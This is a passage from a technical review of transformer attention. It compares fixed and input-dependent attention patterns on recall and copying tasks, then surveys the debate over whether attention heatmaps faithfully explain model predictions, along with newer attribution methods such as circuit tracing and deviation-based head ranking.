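2. The MLP at each position compares the two. It keeps the value if they match and outputs zero otherwise, so only the 8 remains.
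3. In the second layer, the last position averages all nine positions and gets 8/9. Its MLP multiplies the result by nine.

The vectors need to grow with the number of queries, but not with the number of pairs, because every position has to receive all the queries. Relating two sentences can involve many queries at once, since any word in one may need comparing with any word in the other. This may be part of why encoders with fixed mixing do worst on tasks with two texts.

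### The width that models need in practice

Earlier recall tests usually had one query, always at the same position, and fewer than 50 different tokens. Models built from convolutions and multiplication could solve them perfectly. Arora and colleagues made the test more like real text, with several queries at varying positions and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Ordinary attention solved the task at every length with vectors of 64 numbers. The convolution models scored above 90% accuracy only when the vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens.

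As the sequences became longer, the number of different distances between a key's first and second occurrence increased but the number of pairs stayed the same, so this isn't a direct test of the minimum width derived above. A convolution can shift the sequence by, say, ten tokens, and the multiplication then compares each token with the one ten places back. Each distance needs its own shift, which takes up more of the vector. When the filter depended on the input and shifted by exactly the distances at which tokens matched, the required width hardly grew with length.

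The growth in width was measured in two-layer networks. For deeper networks, Arora and colleagues prove that convolutions with multiplication can solve the task with a parameter count roughly proportional to the sequence length, if the number of layers grows as a power of the logarithm of that length.

They prove a lower bound only for RetNet, a model that reads the text token by token into a table of d × d numbers. Recalling any one of N stored bits takes memory on the order of N bits, because the table must already hold the answer to every possible query before the query arrives. The same reasoning applies to fixed patterns, but RetNet's mixing depends on the input, so input-dependent weights are not enough for recall if the model also has to compress the text. Ordinary attention avoids the problem by keeping every token's key and value. In experiments with 8 to 64 pairs in 256 tokens,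 RetNet needed wider vectors as the number of pairs grew.

In real text, recall seems to need attention at only some tokens. Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a convolution model with about 360 million parameters and applied them only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity on repeated token pairs fell from 5.98 to 2.35, which closed 85% of the gap in loss to an ordinary Transformer. Applying attention at randomly chosen tokens instead gave a perplexity of 6.17.

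### State space models with and without fixed parameters

State space models provide independent evidence, since they have no attention at all. In the simplest case, the model keeps one number h as its memory and updates it at every token:

```
h(t) = a · h(t − 1) + b · x(t)
y(t) = c · h(t)
```

If a, b and c are constants, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and the weight on the token k steps back is c·aᵏ·b. With a = 1/2 and b = c = 1, this is the same as mixing with the fixed pattern

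```
      1     0     0
P =  1/2    1     0
     1/4   1/2    1
```

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made these parameters depend on the current token. The simplest version of their design is

```
h(t) = (1 − g(t)) · h(t − 1) + g(t) · x(t)
```

where the model computes g, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. If g is 1 for a number and 0 for a filler word, the model can read a 6 and still hold exactly 6 after any number of fillers. With the constants above, the 6 would fade to 3 after one filler and 1.5 after two, so later layers would have to know how many fillers there had been.

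Gu and Dao tested this with selective copying. The model reads 4,096 tokens, of which all but 16 are filler, and must then repeat those 16. They are at random positions, so no fixed set of distances can locate them. Gu and Dao tried both kinds of parameters in three network designs, two of which also use multiplication.

| Network design | Fixed parameters | Input-dependent parameters |
|---|---|---|
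| Without multiplication | 18.3% | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 99.8% |

This is strong evidence, because only the parameters change within each row. The model only has to tell data from filler, not match keys, so input-dependent mixing is useful for more than lookups. Models with fixed parameters can copy easily when the spacing is constant.

Gu and Dao's second test, in which the model must recall what followed an earlier token, is less informative about fixed mixing. H3 and Hyena, whose parameters are fixed, scored 100% on sequences of 256 tokens, the length used in training. Their scores fell to 40% and 44% at 1,024 tokens, while Mamba stayed at 100% up to a million. Ordinary attention also fell, to between 27% and 68% depending on the position encoding, so fixed parameters can't be the only reason models fail on longer sequences. The test uses a vocabulary of 16 tokens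 and requires the model to remember very little, which may be why fixed parameters were enough at the training length.

### Using depth instead of width

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024), in *Positional Attention*, studied Transformers whose queries and keys come only from vectors that encode positions. Each head learns its own attention pattern and uses it for every input. They proved that such networks can simulate a standard model of parallel computing in which N machines each hold a small part of the data. In every round, each machine does some computation and then sends messages to other machines, and it can choose the recipients based on its data.

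A fixed pattern can't send a message to an address that depends on the data, but it can do so in several steps. The proof uses a Beneš network, a design from telephone switching that has fixed wires and simple switches. By setting the switches, one can connect the inputs to the outputs in any order. In the Transformer, the attention patterns are the wires, and the MLPs have to do the switching, much like the earlier formula that picks one of two numbers. Simulating R rounds takes

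```
number of layers = 2 · R · ⌈log₂ N⌉
```

With 1,024 machines, that is 20 layers per round. Each layer needs two heads for every unit of memory in a machine.

This kind of parallel computer can simulate an ordinary Transformer, so a network with fixed patterns can too, under mild conditions on width. To simulate a Transformer with L layers and N tokens, the fixed-pattern network needs on the order of L · log N layers and N² positions, or about a million positions for a text of 1,000 tokens. Back de Luca and colleagues note that the N² comes from their simulation method and that more efficient methods may exist. The theorem also sets no limit on the size of the MLPs. It therefore shows that networks with fixed patterns can compute what ordinary Transformers compute, but not that it is practical to use them for this.

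Fixed patterns suit some tasks naturally. A network with fixed patterns can find the exact minimum of eight numbers by comparing neighbouring pairs in the first layer, the smaller number from each pair in the second and the remaining two in the third. An ordinary attention head can do this in one layer by giving smaller numbers more weight, but only approximately. If the scores are −10 times the numbers, the head returns 2.00005 for the pair 2 and 3, but 2.03 for 2 and 2.1.

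### Random query and key matrices

Dong and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to go further. For inputs from a bounded range, a single layer of attention followed by an MLP can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens, even if the query and key matrices keep their random starting values.

However, the attention weights still depend on the text, so this is not a result about fixed patterns. Each head computes a different nonlinear function of the text, and the proof treats these functions as random building blocks that training can combine. The proof does not limit the number of heads, so some functions might need far more heads than any real network has. The token vectors must also contain position information.

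### What training finds

A network may be able to express a solution that training doesn't find. In theory, fixed patterns have one advantage in learning. Back de Luca and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between training and test error. For ordinary attention, this limit includes a factor that depends on the size of the query and key matrices and grows exponentially with the number of layers. The factor disappears when the patterns depend only on position. But other parts of the limit also grow with depth, so the advantage can disappear if fixed patterns need more layers.

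In their experiments, both kinds of network learned to sort numbers and to compute running sums, minimums and medians. When the test numbers came from a wider range than the training numbers, the networks with fixed patterns stayed much more accurate. They also did better at tasks such as finding the smallest value among several named categories in a list. This task involves matching names, but the question always comes last, so every position can receive it through a fixed pattern, as in the encoder solution above.

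Networks with fixed patterns did worse on a task that chains several lookups. In "a d c a d a", the last "a" leads back to the previous "a", which "d" follows. That "d" leads back to the earlier "d", which "c" follows, so the answer after two steps is "c". With up to three steps and 30 tokens, ordinary Transformers reached almost zero loss with three layers. The fixed-pattern networks generally did worse and needed more layers. In repeated runs, they also failed on sequences of letters that were not in the training data.

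Back de Luca and colleagues suspect that a solution exists but training has trouble finding it. Some of the networks may also have been too shallow. For 30 machines, the proof's construction takes ten layers per round, but the networks had eight in the runs that varied the amount of training data.

Dong and colleagues tested a longer version of the task, with up to 16 steps and 100 tokens, in networks with five layers. Networks with ordinary attention scored 99.99%, those with random query and key matrices scored 97%, and MixiT scored 49%. The proof would require far more than five layers for fixed patterns, so MixiT's low score doesn't contradict it.

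## What the results mean for attention-based explanations

Even if a Transformer keeps most of its score with the same attention weights for every text, some heads' weights can still help explain what it does with a particular text. The weights of a head that retrieves information can show which earlier token the answer came from, while those of a head whose pattern hardly varies are largely useless for explaining individual texts. The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's behavior predates most of the fixed-pattern results and began with a different kind of network.

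### Reading attention as a heatmap

Researchers often explain a prediction by colouring each word according to its attention weight. If a model rates a film review as negative and "waste" has the darkest colour, a reader would naturally conclude that "waste" led to the negative rating.

An attention-based explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can be one without the other. For example, a heatmap that highlights "waste" is plausible whether or not the model used the word to make its prediction.

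The first tests of faithfulness mostly used recurrent networks. These read a text word by word, usually in both directions, and produce a vector called a hidden state at each word. A single attention layer gives every state a weight, and a classifier receives the weighted sum. Each text therefore has only one row of weights, compared with 144 full patterns in BERT. But the state at "waste" may already contain information about every other word in the review.

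### Different weights for the same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used the gradient, which is how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the word's input, and the change in the output when the word is left out.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means agreement on 70% of pairs. Across their datasets, the average tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent networks, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler networks that process each word separately before the attention layer. A likely reason for the difference is that recurrent networks mix information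 from different words before attention weighs them. Unimportant words in more or less random order could also lower tau, but presumably in both kinds of network.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained networks while keeping the hidden states. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the network's score was 0.01 both times. They found such alternatives for many texts, but rarely for patients whom the network had identified as diabetic from their hospital records, probably because a few words determine those predictions.

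Different attention weights can produce the same output, which partly explains this result. In the three-token example with the values 6, 3 and 0, a head outputs 3 whether it puts all its weight on "chase" or splits the weight equally between "dogs" and "cats". Matching the output of a Transformer head is harder because that output is a vector, often with 64 entries. But in a text of 512 tokens, the head uses 512 weights to compute its output at one token, and keeping both that 64-entry output and the total weight unchanged imposes only 65 conditions. That leaves at least 447 independent ways to change the weights slightly without changing the output.

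### Erasing the sentences with the most weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the classifier. They set selected weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, setting the first to zero changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

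Their main network first weighs the words in each sentence and then the sentences in a document. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the predicted category. This doesn't prove that the network ignored the top sentence, because several sentences may each be enough to show that a question is about sport.

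A fairer test is to erase items in order of importance until the predicted category changes. A good ranking should need few erasures. Serrano and Smith ranked items by their attention weights and by the gradients of the output with respect to those weights. In every network that mixed information between words before the final attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In networks without such mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's comparison of network types, and it matters for Transformers because they mix information between tokens in every layer.

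### Networks with uniform attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without checking whether any trained network would produce them. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, so the search for new weights could adjust about 179 values per review to match a single output.

They first checked whether the tasks needed learned attention, by training the same networks with equal attention weights on all words. This is a fixed pattern, although the recurrent layers below it still carry information between words. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a network finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

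| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Word-by-word network, uniform weights | Same network, learned weights | Same network, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
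| News: world or business | 0.964 | 0.960 | | | |
| Posts: hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 | | | |

Uniform attention did almost as well on the last three datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two topic datasets from their other tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They are right that such datasets are poor tests of attention. But a network trained with learned weights may still rely on them to make its predictions, even if another network can solve the task with uniform weights.

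The next three columns show the results of a test of whether the weights mark useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights they supplied. With the weights from the recurrent network, it scored 0.35 higher on diabetes and 0.01 higher on the short SST reviews than it did with uniform weights.

They also trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. The loss was

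```
loss = (difference in predictions) − λ · (difference in attention weights)
```

where a larger λ rewards greater differences in attention. On IMDb, one such network scored 0.906, about the same as the original, although its weights were quite different (a divergence of 0.41 on a scale that ends at 0.69). So networks with the same behaviour and different heatmaps do exist, as Jain and Wallace had suspected, but the heatmaps could not differ as much as in the search text by text.

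The last column shows how the word-by-word network did with weights from these adversarial networks, at a higher λ. On both sets of film reviews, it did much worse than with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training gives attention weights a meaningful relation to the words. But this doesn't show that the adversarial weights misrepresent the adversarial network. That network may attend to "was" because the hidden state there contains information about "waste". The word-by-word network can't use that information because it receives only the word "was".

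### Later assessments

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the many papers that followed and argued that the answer depends heavily on the task. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) notes that the debate mostly concerns simple recurrent classifiers with one attention layer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) similarly notes a lack of tests on generative models. Fixed-pattern experiments can fill part of this gap because they intervene on attention in Transformers, but they answer a somewhat different question.

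### From fixed patterns to explanations

Hassid and colleagues suggest that explanations taken from attention patterns "might not be crucial for models' success", because some models do reasonably well with constant patterns. But an explanation has to describe how a model reached a particular prediction, and a model can use attention weights to reach it even if it didn't need them.

Models trained with fixed attention patterns are weak evidence about ordinary models. Replacing the patterns of a trained model is more informative, but we can still infer little about individual predictions from a benchmark score. RoBERTa-base's accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 0.91 to 0.87 after the replacement. Since the task has two possible answers, the replacement could have changed as few as 4% of the model's answers or as many as 22%.

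A stronger argument applies to single heads. A head with a fixed pattern gives the same heatmap for any two texts of equal length, so its weights can't explain why the model treats those texts differently. Suppose A and v are the weights and values in one text, and A′ and v′ those in another. The change in the head's output at a given token is exactly

```
Σ A′v′ − Σ Av  =  Σ (A′ − A) v′  +  Σ A (v′ − v)
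```

The first sum on the right is the effect of attending to different places, and the second is the effect of different content arriving from the same places. With a fixed pattern, the first sum is zero. When "wolves" replaces "dogs" in the three-token example, the whole rise from 3 to 5 comes from the values.

With computed weights, the output falls only from 4.7 to 4.3 because two large effects nearly cancel. The new value alone would raise the output by 4.0, but the new weights lower it by 4.4. A heatmap shows only the change in weights.

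A fixed pattern can still help explain what a model is able to do. For example, induction heads depend on a head that always attends to the previous token. This explains a general ability, and the explanation applies equally to every prediction.

In recall tasks, the attention weights change with the text. In the four-pair example, the heatmap highlights the 8 when the text ends in "m" and the 2 when it ends in "t". Fixed patterns fail on such tasks, which confirms that the model needs to choose the position based on the text. Researchers can therefore test whether a head's weights help to explain a particular prediction by replacing that head's pattern with its average, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and checking whether the prediction changes.

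The test can underestimate a head's importance, because another head may compensate and leave the prediction unchanged, as happens when researchers disable parts of language models. It can also overestimate a head's importance, because later layers may handle unfamiliar vectors badly and change the prediction even if the head contributed nothing useful.

### The case against heatmaps and the case for them

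Sceptics have some stronger arguments about Transformers than they had about the recurrent networks of 2019. Each layer mixes the tokens again, so a large weight on "waste" in layer 8 applies to a vector that may contain little information about "waste". Transformers also have far more heads to choose from, and in most of the encoders that Hassid and colleagues tested, half of the attention patterns could be replaced by constant ones with almost no loss in performance. Bastings and Filippova describe a training method that deliberately makes weights misleading by lowering them on chosen words while the model still relies on those words. They ask why anyone would use attention to explain a model's output when other methods, such as gradients, measure the effect of each input word on it.

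Heatmaps may also fail to show the difference between success and failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested what happens when a prompt tells a model not to use a certain word. It reports that, in the cases where most failures occurred, the model gave the forbidden word in the instruction 1.1% of its attention when it failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" got 0.6% either way. These are averages over all heads, so they could hide a difference in a few important heads.

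The best argument for using attention weights as explanations is that the model multiplies its values by them. A gradient only estimates what would happen if an input changed slightly, and when attention weights disagree with gradients, the disagreement doesn't show which measure is wrong. Jain and Wallace warn against treating gradients as the truth, and *Order in the Court* (2021) found that explanation methods often disagree. A second set of weights that produces the same output doesn't refute the first, because the model computed only the first.

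This argument supports using a single head's attention weights once an intervention has shown that the head matters. It gives little support to the usual heatmap, which averages many heads and treats each token's vector as if it still represented one word.

### Adding what the weights leave out

One improvement is to take account of the size of the values. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this in 2020, and *Order in the Court* lists it among the remedies for problems with raw weights. The contribution of token j to token i then has the size

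```
contribution(i, j) = A(i, j) · ‖v(j)‖
```

where v(j) is the value vector after the head's part of the output matrix. If a full stop gets a weight of 0.8 but its value has length 0.1, it contributes 0.08. A noun with a weight of 0.2 and a value of length 3 contributes 0.6. The correction matters for models like the translation system of Ferrando and Costa-jussà, which puts much of its attention on tokens with almost empty values.

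Unlike raw weights, these contributions vary between texts even when the pattern is fixed. At "cats", "dogs" contributes 2 and "wolves" contributes 4, though both have a weight of one third. The size of a contribution doesn't show whether it pushes the model towards its answer or away from it, but gradients can help show this. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and ignores negative gradients. Serrano and Smith had found that ranking weights by a similar product often required even fewer erasures than ranking them by gradients alone.

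Other methods follow information through several layers. Attention rollout, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists as one of two standard methods for Transformers, multiplies the patterns of successive layers:

```
rollout = ½(A_L + I) · ... · ½(A₂ + I) · ½(A₁ + I)
```

The identity matrix I stands for the residual connection. For two layers that both use the fixed pattern in the three-token example, the rollout at "cats" is 0.32 for the first word, 0.24 for "chase" and 0.44 for "cats". These values are the same whether the first word is "dogs" or "wolves", so multiplying fixed patterns doesn't make them more specific to a text. The other method, relevance propagation, starts from the model's output score and divides it among the parts of each layer, including the feed-forward layers, keeping the total the same. It can therefore assign relevance to the values and the feed-forward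 layers, which do all the text-specific computation in a network with fixed patterns.

### Why a head attends where it does

A head does two separate things, and Elhage and colleagues made this explicit in 2021 in *A mathematical framework for transformer circuits*. As Adler and colleagues summarise it, the query-key circuit determines where a head attends, and the output-value circuit determines what it writes as a result. For token vectors x(i) and x(j), leaving out scaling and normalisation, they are

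```
score(i, j)   = x(i)ᵀ · W_Qᵀ W_K · x(j)
written by j  = W_O W_V · x(j)
```

Fixing an attention pattern removes the step that computes attention weights from the input, but keeps the step that uses the weights to combine value vectors. An attention heatmap shows only the weights.

Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2025, concentrates on what happens after a head's attention pattern has been computed. It describes the model's vectors as sums of features, which are directions that tend to have a recognisable meaning, and draws a graph of how features affect one another on a given prompt. The method holds the attention patterns at the values the model computed for that prompt, which makes each head linear and the effect of one feature on another easy to calculate. The patterns still differ from prompt to prompt, so they are not fixed in the sense used for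 PAPA or MixiT.

For recall, this leaves out the most interesting step. The graph can show the 8 moving from position 4 to the final token, but not that the head chose position 4 because "m" came before it. Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Because the score is a product of two vectors, and each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

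```
score(i, j) = Σ over features a at i and b at j of  aᵀ · W_Qᵀ W_K · b
```

In the recall example, most of the score of 5 would come from one pair of features: "this token is m" at the final position and "the previous token was m" at position 4. This explains why the final position attends to position 4, while a heatmap shows only how strongly it does.

### A baseline for what is specific to a text

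Even a faithful account of a head may describe something it does in every text. To find what is unusual, one needs to know what the head normally does. Adler and colleagues use the averages by word type that they also used to replace attention in Pythia. For a given text, they calculate the output ẑ that a head would have if its weights and values were typical of the words present, and compare it with the real output z:

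```
deviation = 1 − cosine similarity of z and ẑ
```

The deviation is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Adler and colleagues split it into a part due to unusual weights and a part due to unusual values. The split has the same form as the comparison of two texts above, except that the average takes the place of the first text:

```
z − ẑ  =  Σ (A − Â) v  +  Σ Â (v − μ)
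```

Here  stands for the typical weights and μ for the typical values. The table gives deviations averaged over all heads on the four kinds of prompt used in the earlier replacement tests. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Prompt | GPT-2: total | From weights | From values | Gemma-2-2B: total | From weights | From values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
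| Worked examples | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Web text | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Random tokens, no repeat | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Deviation is highest when the answer depends on the prompt. But in GPT-2, attention weights deviate as much on random tokens without a repeat as on web text, although the random tokens contain nothing to learn from. These tokens occur in combinations that the averages don't cover, which makes the weights look unusual. A high deviation is therefore a reason to examine a head, but it doesn't prove that the head attends to useful information.

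### Ranking heads by deviation

Adler and colleagues ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 by averaging each head's real and predicted outputs for every common word type, then comparing the averages. Differences that cancel out over many texts therefore don't affect the ranking.

The top twenty heads include three induction heads and five of the eleven heads that earlier work had identified as name movers. Name movers copy a name from earlier in a sentence, for example to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" when Mary has already appeared. Five other heads mainly carry information about positions, and four seem to move content such as the topic of a document. Adler and colleagues could not work out what the remaining three do.

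Splitting a head's deviation into a part from unusual attention weights and a part from unusual values shows how much a heatmap would miss. In one induction head, the weights account for 0.17 of a deviation of 0.29, and the values for the rest. In one name mover head, the weights account for only 0.08 of 0.25. That head's values already contain information from elsewhere in the text, so a map of where it attends gives a poor idea of what it contributes.

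Several heads near the bottom of the ranking always attend to the previous token. Averages by word type predict such a head badly on any single text because they ignore order. Over many texts, however, the head's output for each word type reflects which words usually come before that type, and the averages capture this. These heads supply the induction heads with information they need, so a low rank doesn't mean a head is unimportant. Adler and colleagues suggest that lookups generally work in two steps, in which one head marks every token by the same rule and a later head uses the marks in a way that depends on the text.

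Deviation also identifies induction heads as they form. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the correlation across heads between deviation and scores on a standard induction test was not significant up to training step 256. It reached 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 as induction heads appeared.

### Function vectors

A ranking can agree with known roles without showing that the measured deviation affects the model's answers. Adler and colleagues tested whether it does using function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. Suppose a model reads "hot: cold, fast: slow" and similar pairs. Summing the outputs of a few heads at the final colon gives a vector that represents the task. When researchers add this vector to the model's internal state on the prompt "good:", the model may answer "bad", even though the prompt contains no examples.

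Todd and colleagues choose the heads by causal mediation. They scramble the answers in the examples, restore one head's normal output at a time, and measure how much the right answer recovers. Adler and colleagues choose the ten heads with the largest deviation on the task, which needs only one run of the model per prompt and no scrambled examples. They also tried using the deviations themselves as the vector instead of the full outputs. The table shows how often Gemma-2-2B then gave the right answer without examples.

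| Task | Mediation heads, full outputs | Mediation heads, deviations | Deviation heads, full outputs | Deviation heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capitals | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Languages of countries | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Currencies of countries | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |
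| Average | 38% | 58% | 42% | 39% |

The two complete methods, in the first and last columns, perform almost equally on average but very differently on individual tasks. Choosing heads by deviation fails completely on capitals and currencies, so it isn't a reliable replacement for causal tests. The two methods share only two or three of their ten heads on each task. In GPT-J, a larger model, they share four to seven and perform equally well.

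Subtracting the typical output helps even for heads that were not selected by deviation. With the mediation heads, it raises the average from 38% to 58% and doesn't lower the score on any task. This suggests that a head's full output contains much that is unrelated to the task, and that removing this part leaves a better description of what the examples contributed.

In GPT-2, the deviation vector encodes only the general kind of answer. After Adler and colleagues added the vector for capitals, the model named a capital city for all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one.
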